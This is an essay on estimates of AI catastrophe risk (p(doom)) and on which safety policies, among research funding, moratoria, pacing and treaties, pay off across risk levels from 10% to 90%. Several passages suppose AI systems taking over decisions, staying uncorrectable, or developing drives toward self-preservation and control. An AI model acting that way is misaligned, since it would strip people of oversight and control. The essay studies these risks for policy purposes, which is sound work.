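# Which AI safety policies hold up whether the risk of catastrophe is 10% or 90%

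## What a catastrophe estimate says and what it leaves out

AI safety policy covers the laws, spending, company rules and international agreements meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from doing severe harm. The gravest harm under discussion is that AI systems more capable than people will kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Among people who take this danger seriously, some put the chance near 10% and others above 90%. Governments and companies have to choose policies before this disagreement is settled, so it helps to know which policies are worth having at both ends of that range and which are worth having only at one.

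A catastrophe estimate is a person's probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Journalists and researchers often call it p(doom). A robust policy is better than its alternatives at every estimate from 10% to 90%, while a policy that flips is better at some estimates in that range and worse at others. Two people can give the same estimate and believe quite different things, so it takes some care with the estimates to tell robust policies from those that flip.

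### Two people who both say 50%

People who estimate the risk of catastrophe often have different events in mind. Some mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers counts only extinction and says he is far too uncertain to argue for any particular position. In September 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Someone could agree with Christiano and still think extinction unlikely.

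Forecasting studies often use another event, the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls harm on roughly that scale catastrophic if humanity could eventually recover, and existential if it never could. A forecast of mass death therefore includes some disasters that humanity could recover from and leaves out a takeover in which few people die.

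The period an estimate covers matters as much. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. That is a much more alarming claim than 10% by 2100, which is itself more alarming than 10% with no date.

An estimate also depends on what a person takes for granted. Suppose Ruth says 50% and means the chance of extinction by 2100, all things considered. Tom also says 50%, but he means the chance of losing control by 2100 *if* someone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work). Tom thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds it by then. Leaving aside any danger from weaker AI, his unconditional estimate of losing control is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If he also expects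 half of such losses of control to end in extinction by 2100, his estimate of extinction is 10%, a fifth of Ruth's.

### The risk before anyone acts

An estimate can also be ambiguous about which policies it assumes, and this is probably the most important ambiguity for policy. Judging a policy requires the baseline risk, which is the chance of catastrophe if nobody adopts that policy. But people usually report a forecast of what will actually happen, which already accounts for the policies they expect.

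The conversion is simple. Call the baseline risk B. Let q be the chance that governments adopt the policy, and let r be its risk reduction, meaning the share of the baseline risk that it removes. The forecast F is then an average over the two cases:

F = (1 − q) × B + q × (1 − r) × B = B × (1 − qr)

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 22%, and thinks an AI treaty has a 70% chance of happening and would remove 80% of the risk. Her baseline risk, meaning the risk without a treaty, is 0.22 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.8), or 50%. A colleague also forecasts 22% but sees no chance of a treaty, so his baseline risk is 22%. If he agrees that a treaty would remove 80% of the risk, it would lower the risk by about 18 percentage points on his estimate, compared with 40 on hers. Citing her 22% as a reason to drop the treaty would be circular, since her forecast is that low partly because she expects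 the treaty to happen.

Some catastrophe estimates are low partly because the forecasters expect policy to work. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts and experienced forecasters about AI disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to trigger protective rules before deaths got that high (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Grey and Segerie also note that published estimates depend on what each person assumes about how institutions will respond.

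A few surveys instead ask for something closer to a baseline. The organisers of a 2026 public event at Harvard University borrowed a question from an earlier survey of AI researchers and added the word "unimpeded" in parentheses. Their audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the researchers. Besides the wording, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several possible reasons for the gap: people who were already worried chose to attend, the answers came in bands, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the two surveys. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap comes from the added word.

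One person can also hold several baselines at once, because the baseline depends on the policy being judged. The baseline for a rule about chips includes whatever safety research and disclosure laws that person already expects, but the baseline for deciding whether to fund that research excludes it and may include the chip rule.

### How far apart the estimates are

The best-known early comparison is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Both estimates predate ChatGPT and are now dated. Nobody, including the participants, has a track record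 on questions about the end of the century.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The broadest version of the question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" with no date. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high answers. It suits a reader who wants to give every respondent's view equal weight.

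One criticism of the survey, made in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is that its questions inflate concern. AI Impacts had randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the extinction question, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%, according to its *FAQ*. That is a decent response to the complaint about wording, but it doesn't show that the respondents are good forecasters. Grace and colleagues themselves caution that expertise in AI research is different from expertise in prediction.

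Newer estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on the pace of AI progress. In the 2026 panel study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to consider a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, or a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert put the chance of an AI disaster killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. The estimates for 2050 were 1% and 5%.

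Individuals give higher estimates, though journalists mostly ask people known for worrying about AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Axios lists Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, at 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Elon Musk at around 20%. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, said 20% in 2023. The highest estimates come from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, at 99.99%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, at almost 100%.

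Sources can differ even on one person's estimate. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, puts the risk at 10–20%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists his estimate as about 50%. Hinton has said that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Many informed people put the risk below 10%. The median AI researcher did so in 2023 on the broadest question, as did the experts and superforecasters of 2022. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one. In March 2026, users of the prediction site Metaculus estimated that AI adds about 3 percentage points to the chance of near or total extinction by 2100. Growiec and Prettner repeat the caveat that forecasts on such sites are probably biased toward optimism, since nobody loses points for having wrongly predicted survival. Harford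 (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites a project in which AI systems also gave a low estimate, putting the chance that AI kills around a billion people by 2050 at under 5%.

The range from 10% to 90% therefore covers people who already take the danger seriously, and a policy that passes at 10% may still fail for someone who puts the risk at 1%. Some of those low estimates would be higher if people reported a baseline risk, which leaves out the effect of the policies they expect. But someone at 0.38% would have to expect policy to reduce the risk a great deal for their baseline to reach 10%.

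*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle nine-tenths fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than among human researchers. The models learned from much the same text, so their answers are not 241 independent opinions, and their agreement may only show what that text contains.

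### One total, several sets of reasons

Two people who agree on the event, the date and the policies can reach the same number for different reasons. The economists Growiec and Prettner split an estimate into four probabilities. The first, p1, is the chance that transformative AI arrives within the period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The second, p2, is the chance that such AI takes over the most important decisions. This need not involve force, since people might hand over the decisions to save money or keep up with competitors. If AI does take over, p3 is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. If its goals are good at first, p4 is the chance that it cannot be corrected when circumstances change or its goals drift.

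There are two paths to catastrophe in this scheme, one through bad goals at the outset and one through good goals that later go wrong:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

If every step has a 50% chance, the first path has probability 0.125 and the second 0.0625, for a total of about 19%. Growiec and Prettner show that very different beliefs can lead to similar totals. The table gives three of their examples. Its last column, calculated from the same four numbers, gives the probability of what they call cornucopia, in which AI takes over, has good goals, stays correctable and makes humanity immensely rich.

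| Beliefs | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Catastrophe | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds at every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| AI certain to arrive, takeover unlikely | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| AI certain to arrive, takeover likely, good goals likely | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

These three people would have reason to disagree about policy. Halting AI development could forfeit what the person in the bottom row sees as a 65% chance of enormous wealth, compared with a 6% chance for the person in the top row, although their catastrophe estimates are only four points apart. They would also value safety research differently. A research programme that halved p3 and changed nothing else would remove about a sixth of the risk in the top row, about 12% in the middle row and about 24% in the bottom row. Halving p2, say by keeping people in charge of important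 decisions, would remove half the risk in every row.

Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that the four probabilities are guesses. To their knowledge, nobody has asked experts to estimate these components, so they chose values that produce totals close to well-known people's estimates. The scheme also assumes that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover. This leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI as a weapon, so someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics would need to add a term to the formula.

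### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers one possible explanation for why the components differ so much from person to person. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk and how well they knew various technical concepts. Their answers fell into two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving system, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent and expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. In the formula, someone who holds the tool view has a low p2, so the later terms barely affect their estimate.

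Professions differed widely on the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. On a five-point scale of agreement with that claim, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who think the risks are overstated still think they deserve attention.

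Field also found that the least worried experts knew the least about safety research. Some 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The survey cannot establish that reading more would change the sceptics' minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. The sample is also weak. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, only about a tenth of respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came through a single fellowship programme. The two clusters are plausible, but the sizes of the gaps are less reliable.

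### The policies to compare

Seven kinds of policy come up repeatedly in these arguments. One is funding safety research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend and how to tell when they do not. Another is transparency rules, which require developers to disclose their safety plans, test results and serious incidents. A third is compute monitoring, which tracks where advanced AI chips are and what large clusters of them are doing.

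A moratorium halts development of AI above some level of capability, for a fixed time or until developers meet a condition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a worldwide one. Pacing uses rules to slow frontier development without stopping it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

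Racing means that a country or company develops AI faster and with less caution to stay ahead of a rival. Limits on open-weight models restrict the release of models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

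## How to find the estimate at which a policy starts to pay

Each of these policies has a downside. Safety research uses money and talent that could go elsewhere, disclosure rules take up companies' time, and a moratorium delays whatever good advanced AI would bring. A short calculation gives each policy's break-even probability, the baseline risk at which its benefit equals its downside.

### The formula

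Let a good outcome be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Let p be the baseline risk (B in the earlier conversion) and r the risk reduction. The policy reduces the value of a good outcome by a share c, through lost growth, delay or lost freedom. If c is 0.3, a good outcome with the policy is worth 70% of one without it.

Without the policy, a good outcome has probability 1 − p. The expected value, meaning the average over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is therefore also 1 − p. The policy lowers the risk to p(1 − r), which raises the probability of a good outcome to 1 − p(1 − r), but that outcome is now worth only 1 − c. The policy beats inaction when

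(1 − p(1 − r)) × (1 − c) > 1 − p

Multiplying out the left side and cancelling leaves

p × r × (1 − c) > c × (1 − p)

The left side is the gain in cases where the policy prevents a catastrophe. The right side is the loss in cases where things would have gone well anyway. Solving for p gives

break-even probability = c ÷ (c + r × (1 − c))

When c is small, the break-even is close to c ÷ r, so halving c lowers it about as much as doubling the risk reduction, r. Greater effectiveness can't lower the break-even below c, its value when a policy removes all of the risk (r = 1). Someone who puts the baseline risk at 10% should therefore reject any policy that sacrifices 30% of a good future, even one certain to work.

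This example uses invented numbers. A package of safety research and disclosure rules lowers the value of a good outcome by 1% and reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fifth. Its break-even estimate is 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99), or about 5%, so it is better than inaction at any estimate from 10% to 90%. A moratorium lowers the value of a good outcome by 30% and halves the risk. Its break-even estimate is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 46%.

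### Compare with the best alternative

The 46% figure applies to a government whose only other option is to do nothing. But a government that can halt AI development can presumably also pass the cheap package. Suppose it has done so, leaving 80% of the baseline risk, and that a moratorium would halve the remaining risk. The moratorium is then worthwhile only if the remaining risk exceeds 46%, so the baseline risk must exceed 0.46 ÷ 0.8, or about 58%.

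The table gives the expected value of each choice at three levels of baseline risk.

| Choice | Risk 10% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Package | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Package plus moratorium | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

At a risk of 50%, a campaigner could truthfully claim that the package and the moratorium together are better than doing nothing, by 0.55 to 0.50. Yet the package alone is better still, at 0.59. The combination beats inaction at any risk above about 42%, so between 42% and 58% a comparison with inaction favours a moratorium that makes things worse. (The gap of 0.04 at 50% is the regret of adding the moratorium there, meaning how far it falls short of the best choice.)

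The package is part of the best choice in every column, including the last, where the moratorium has already halved the risk. In that column, the package is worth adopting only if the baseline risk is at least 4.8% ÷ 0.5, or about 9.6%, which is just below the bottom of the 10–90% range. If a second effective policy were in force alongside the moratorium, the package would no longer be worth adopting at 10%. So whether a policy is robust can depend on which other policies are already in force.

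### Disagreement over how much a policy helps

The formula depends on r as well as p, and people disagree about r at least as much. One example is responsible scaling policies, which are commitments by AI companies to strengthen their protections, or stop, when their models reach dangerous capabilities. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* suggests that a very good version, including international regulation, might cut the risk tenfold, which makes r 0.9. A commenter called this "wild" and, after some discussion, settled on dividing the risk by about 1.25, which makes r 0.2.

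They disagreed about how hard it is to make AI do what people intend. The commenter thought this difficulty largely determines the outcome, and guessed that a thousandfold increase in effort would remove perhaps 20% of the risk. Christiano thought that so much effort, with years of delay, would remove much more. He also saw a significant chance of delaying long enough for other technologies or better institutions to arrive.

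Suppose such a regime reduced the value of a good outcome by 30%, a figure that neither of them gave. It would break even at a risk of 32% with Christiano's r and at 68% with the commenter's. Two people who both put the risk at 50% could therefore disagree about the regime because they used different values of r. If the reduction were 5%, the break-even risks would be about 6% and 21%, and anyone who put the risk above 21% could support the regime whichever r was right.

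Christiano's essay adds that a durable, enforced global pause would lower the risk further but have major drawbacks. For someone who starts at 90% and accepts the tenfold cut, the remaining risk is 9%, so even a pause that removed all of it would be worth at most 9% of the value of a good outcome.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) partly because it leaves r out. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he writes that "you want action-conditional doom", meaning the chance of catastrophe given a particular course of action. Two such estimates, one with a policy and one without, give both p and r. Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. One commenter replied that no policy guarantees this, and asked whether he meant a policy that lowers the risk to 50%, 10%, 1% or zero. The break-even formula avoids this problem because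 it compares a policy's reduction in risk with the policy's cost, so it needs no target level of risk.

A few people have published estimates of this kind. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at 25% if developers race and 72% with the verified slowdown (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). The baseline risk is then 75%, and the slowdown cuts it by about 63%, to 28%.

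Given both numbers, the formula also shows how much of the value of a good outcome a policy can give up and still be worthwhile. On Lifland's estimates, the slowdown beats racing unless it gives up more than 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.72, or 65%, of that value. But he also estimates a 45% chance of avoiding takeover if the United States regulates its own companies without a deal. The slowdown beats that alternative only if it gives up less than 38%.

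The same scenario puts the chance that anything like its plan happens at only 3–15%. This does not affect the break-even. A campaign that makes a policy slightly more likely yields a small fraction of the policy's net benefit, and that fraction is positive whenever the net benefit is. Low odds are a reason to spend effort elsewhere, but they don't make a good policy bad. The exception is a campaign likely to end in a different, worse policy.

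### What it is worth to learn the true risk

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if transformative AI came soon, he would put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI anywhere from 10% to 90%. Someone that uncertain can ask how much better their choice of policy would be, on average, if they first learned the true baseline risk. This improvement is called the value of information.

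If risks of 10%, 50% and 90% are equally likely, someone who has to choose now among the three options in the table should take the package, which averages 0.594, compared with 0.554 for the package plus the moratorium. Someone who first learns the true risk would still choose the package at 10% and 50%, but would add the moratorium at 90%. That raises the average to 0.649, so the information is worth about 0.055, which is 5.5% of the value of a good outcome and more than five times the value given up by adopting the package.

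If the moratorium is not an option, the information has no value, because the package beats inaction at all three levels of risk and no discovery about the risk would change the choice. Likewise, a disagreement over numbers matters for action exactly when it changes which option is best.

The value of the information also depends on how far apart the possibilities are. It is worth nothing to someone certain that the risk is 50%, but about 0.083 to someone who thinks the risk is either 10% or 90%, with equal odds, even though the average risk is 50% in both cases. In the example, it is enough to know whether the risk is above or below 58%, so a study that could reliably establish this would be as useful as one that measured the risk to a decimal place.

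These figures are upper limits, since no real study reveals the true risk. A study also helps only if its results come before the decision and the people deciding believe them.

*How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* describes how the forum writer Froolow reached similar advice by a different method. Froolow added uncertainty about each input to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of AI risk, and concluded that low-risk worlds are more likely than they intuitively seem. He advised funders to prepare one strategy for a high-risk world and another for a low-risk one, and to spend much more on finding out which they are in. He also suggested studying narrower questions, such as whether people could stop an AI that already had substantial resources. That seems sensible, because evidence on such a question can change r as well as p.

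### Do precise estimates matter?

People disagree about whether this kind of precision is worth having. In *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization*, the forum writer harsimony argues that pinning down the risk between 1% and 99% would hardly change the list of projects worth pursuing. Harsimony thinks even a 1% risk would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other catastrophes seem less likely. Harsimony also asks readers to name a project they would exclude at 1–10% but include at 90–99%.

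There is a good argument for this view when the projects are cheap. If c is close to zero, the benefit of a project is roughly p × r. A research project that removes twice as much of the risk as another for the same money is then twice as good whether the risk is 10% or 90%, as long as each project's r stays the same, so the ranking of projects doesn't depend on p.

Carl Shulman, who works on prioritisation, replied that his experience was the opposite. He would happily give up billions of dollars of risk reduction for robust, broadly credible estimates. He said estimates affect how budgets are divided across causes and, more importantly, help show whether some interventions help or harm. Whether racing for advanced AI is harmful, for instance, depends on how the danger of an accidental catastrophe compares with the danger of someone else getting there first. The estimates also affect how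 long companies will delay a release for safety testing.

Shulman quoted Karnofsky on the same point. Karnofsky wrote that if there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, funders could focus on persuading people to coordinate. If there were good arguments that it is not, they could speed up the countries and companies most likely to make wise decisions. Speeding up AI development is good if alignment is not very hard, but could be disastrous if it is.

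Shulman is right that the risk estimate matters for budgets. A project that removes a fifth of the risk lowers it by 2 percentage points if the baseline is 10% and by 18 if it is 90%. The larger reduction is worth nine times as much, which is a strong reason to move money from other causes. He is also right, at least about expensive policies, that the estimate can determine whether a policy does good or harm. The hypothetical moratorium answers harsimony's challenge because it does harm at 10% and good at 90%.

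For most policies, knowing that the risk is above 1% isn't enough to settle whether they do more good than harm, although Harsimony replied that it should be. At a baseline risk of 1%, a policy that gives up more than 1% of the value of a good outcome does more harm than good, even if it removes all the risk. A policy that removes a fifth of the risk would have to give up less than about 0.2%.

Harsimony was also surprised that anyone would rather know for certain that the risk was 10% than spend billions on reducing it. But nobody can choose the answer before asking. In the example, an answer of 10% would change nothing, so the whole value of asking comes from the chance that the answer is 90%. The calculation above covers a single decision-maker, but the "broadly credible" estimates Shulman wants could change many decisions at once if rival companies and governments all believed them.

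harsimony's reply wrongly treats a fall in risk from 10% to 1% and a fall from 99% to 90% as each multiplying the expected value of the future by ten. Only the second does, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%. The first raises it from 90% to 99%, which multiplies it by only 1.1. Both add nine percentage points, so they are worth the same on the scale used here, even though the first removes 90% of the risk and the second about 9%.

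Another commenter pointed out that the biggest risk is not always the best one to work on, because the value of the work depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose AI carries a 1% risk and a grant would remove a hundredth of it, while an engineered pandemic carries a 0.5% risk and the same grant would remove a tenth of that. The grant would do five times as much good if spent on the pandemic risk.

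The forum user who relayed Froolow's advice also asked for concrete thresholds and made up an example: racing would be the policy if the risk is below 2%, a last resort between 2% and 10%, and ruled out above 10%. Shulman hadn't offered anything so specific. A break-even probability is a threshold of this kind, and each policy has its own. The user also wondered whether Carlsmith's move from an estimate of about 5% to one above 10% changed any of his recommendations. In the invented example with a break-even probability of 58%, the move would change nothing if his new estimate was still well below that.

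### Where the simple model can mislead

The formula treats r as fixed, but r may depend on p. Some people put the risk very high because they think aligning AI is close to impossible. If they are right, a few years' delay may not help much. Suppose the invented moratorium removes half of the remaining risk when the baseline is 60% but only a tenth when it is 90%. It would then be worth adding at 60% but not at 90%, and people at both ends of the range would be right to reject it. Zvi Mowshowitz grants a version of this point in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. He writes that to justify the slowdown in *AI 2040*, alignment has to be hard enough to require it and still "doable enough" to finish before the agreement unravels.

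The share of risk a policy removes can also rise with the baseline risk. According to Hamamoto, *AI 2040* puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 10% to 55% in a race and 70% to 81% under the verified slowdown, depending on the author. These ranges imply that the slowdown removes at least two-thirds of the risk for Daniel Kokotajlo, who is the most pessimistic about racing, and at most 58% for Ryan Greenblatt, who is the most optimistic. Kokotajlo thus has a higher baseline and a lower break-even, so the two disagree more about the policy than their catastrophe estimates alone would suggest.

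Estimates of r also depend heavily on the starting point. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of takeover at 75% if developers make almost no effort to prevent it and 7% with strong international cooperation. This reduction of about 91% is far above the 58% limit in the comparison with racing, where developers do spend a little on safety. Someone who cites the 91% figure to support a treaty also credits the treaty with precautions that companies might take without one.

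Policies can add dangers of their own. In an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that if countries agree to slow down and the agreement later collapses, they may race again with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. *AI 2040* includes plans to destroy new data centres if the agreement collapses. In the discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a defender of the plan gave the deal about a 50% chance of dissolving or seriously weakening before 2040.

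Even a small added risk matters for a cheap policy. Suppose the invented package had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. This acts as an extra cost, raising c from 1% to about 3% and the break-even estimate from 5% to 13%. The package would no longer be robust, because someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% would do better without it.

A catastrophe may not be worth zero either. A takeover that left people alive and comfortable would be bad, but better than extinction, while a future full of suffering could be worse than extinction. If a catastrophe is worth v, and the policy's cost falls only on good outcomes, the break-even becomes

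c ÷ (c + r × (1 − c − v))

For the moratorium considered alone, setting v at 0.2 raises the break-even estimate from 46% to about 55%. Setting v at −1, so that a catastrophe is as bad as a good outcome is good, lowers it to 26%. Two people with the same estimate of catastrophe could therefore disagree about the moratorium only because they set v differently.

A policy might also make good outcomes better. Lifland gives a 10% chance of a "great future" after a race and 42% with the verified slowdown. Dividing these by his chances of avoiding takeover gives the chance that a world without takeover turns out great, which is 40% after a race and 58% after a slowdown. If great futures are what matter, c is negative on his estimates, and the policy is worth adopting at any baseline risk. These figures leave out the losses from delay itself, which Kokotajlo also thinks are modest. He expects the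 economy could double every year even under the slowdown.

The risk estimate at which a policy breaks even depends heavily on what people count as a loss. For someone who cares mainly about a future lasting 10,000 years, a ten-year delay loses about 0.1% of that future, so a moratorium that halved the risk of catastrophe would break even at a risk of 0.2%. The same delay could easily lose 30% of what matters to someone who cares mainly about people alive today, because some of them would die before the benefits arrived. Published models of halting AI need an assumption about what counts as a loss before they can support any recommendation.

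## Funding safety research

Safety research costs little compared with the value of the future it might protect, so it breaks even at a low probability of catastrophe. Many people who worry about AI conclude that more research is worth funding at any substantial estimate of the risk. The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the most detailed economic case in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, having asked in an earlier paper whether they should. His main calculation counts only the deaths of people already alive.

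### From the value of a life to a share of GDP

US agencies value an average American life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. Figures like this reflect what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, the country could spread the payment over twenty years, at roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

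Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, similarly find that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general. They prefer this argument to one based on the very long-run future because the latter would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, so democratic governments cannot use it.

The 5% is what it would be worth paying to remove a 1% risk entirely. Research might remove only a little of that risk, so the answer also depends on how much risk the money removes.

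### Jones's model

Jones models a society that spends a share s of its GDP on safety each year for ten years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. In the terms used so far, his assumption about effectiveness is

r = φ × (1 − e^(−αs))

Here r is the risk reduction, φ is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. In Jones's baseline case, the risk is 1%, φ is one half, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk (which makes α about 6.9). That spending would therefore lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Jones offers no data for these effectiveness figures, and he varies them widely.

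In the model's baseline case, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The best share falls to 5.9% if money can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if society also values one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with the risk drawn evenly from 0% to 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. From these runs, Jones draws his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios, even with no weight on future generations.

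These shares look too high on Jones's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 per person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model measures the value of a life in years of consumption but compares that value with only one of the ten years of spending.

Counting all ten years changes the answer a lot at low risks. At a risk of 1%, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. It would probably also be zero in most of the simulated runs, since none has a risk above 2%. Valuing one future generation would bring the best share at 1% risk back up to about 2.7% of GDP. The table counts the full cost, keeps Jones's other baseline assumptions, and extends the calculation to higher risks.

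| Baseline risk | Safety bought by the first dollar | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.42 | 0% |
| 10% | $4.20 | 16% |
| 50% | $21 | 33% |
| 90% | $38 | 38% |

Under these assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile at a baseline risk of about 2.4%. Jones's main result therefore does not hold for many of the risk levels he simulated, but it holds comfortably at 10% and above if his effectiveness figures are roughly right.

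### Why the value of a life can't be scaled up to a 90% risk

Multiplying $10 million by 90% gives $9 million per person, which is more than a century of US output and impossible to pay. The $10 million figure is a rate for small trades, which leave people about as rich as before. As people give up more of their income, they have to cut things they need more. In Jones's model, a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. If every dollar mattered equally, the best shares in the table would be about 21% for a 10% risk and 52% for a 90% risk, instead of 16% and 38%. Either way, a ninefold increase in risk multiplies the best share by only about two and a half, mainly because each further dollar of research removes less risk than the one before.

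The 38% figure therefore depends on Jones's assumption about how much more a dollar matters as people get poorer, and nobody has observed a whole society paying to avoid a 90% risk of death. People who expect to die soon may also care less about keeping their money, and so be willing to pay more. These uncertainties matter little for a small budget, because the $10 million figure applies to small trades, such as a programme that lowers a 90% risk slightly and takes a tiny part of anyone's income.

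### What funders spend now

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that the main philanthropic funders expect to give a total of about $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, up from about $570 million in 2025. The total counts some money twice, because some funders give through others, and it includes policy work and training as well as research. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

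AI companies also do their own safety research. Anthropic estimates that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). That share is hard to convert into dollars.

One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion, according to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), a forum summary of Jones's paper. That sum is more than 150 times the grants expected this year, so today's budgets are close to the "first dollar" in the table.

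### What the next billion has to achieve

If each life is valued at $10 million, lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about $34 trillion for the roughly 340 million people in the United States. An extra $1 billion for safety research therefore pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.00003 percentage points. That is one part in 340,000 of the risk if the baseline is 10%, or one part in 3 million if it is 90%.

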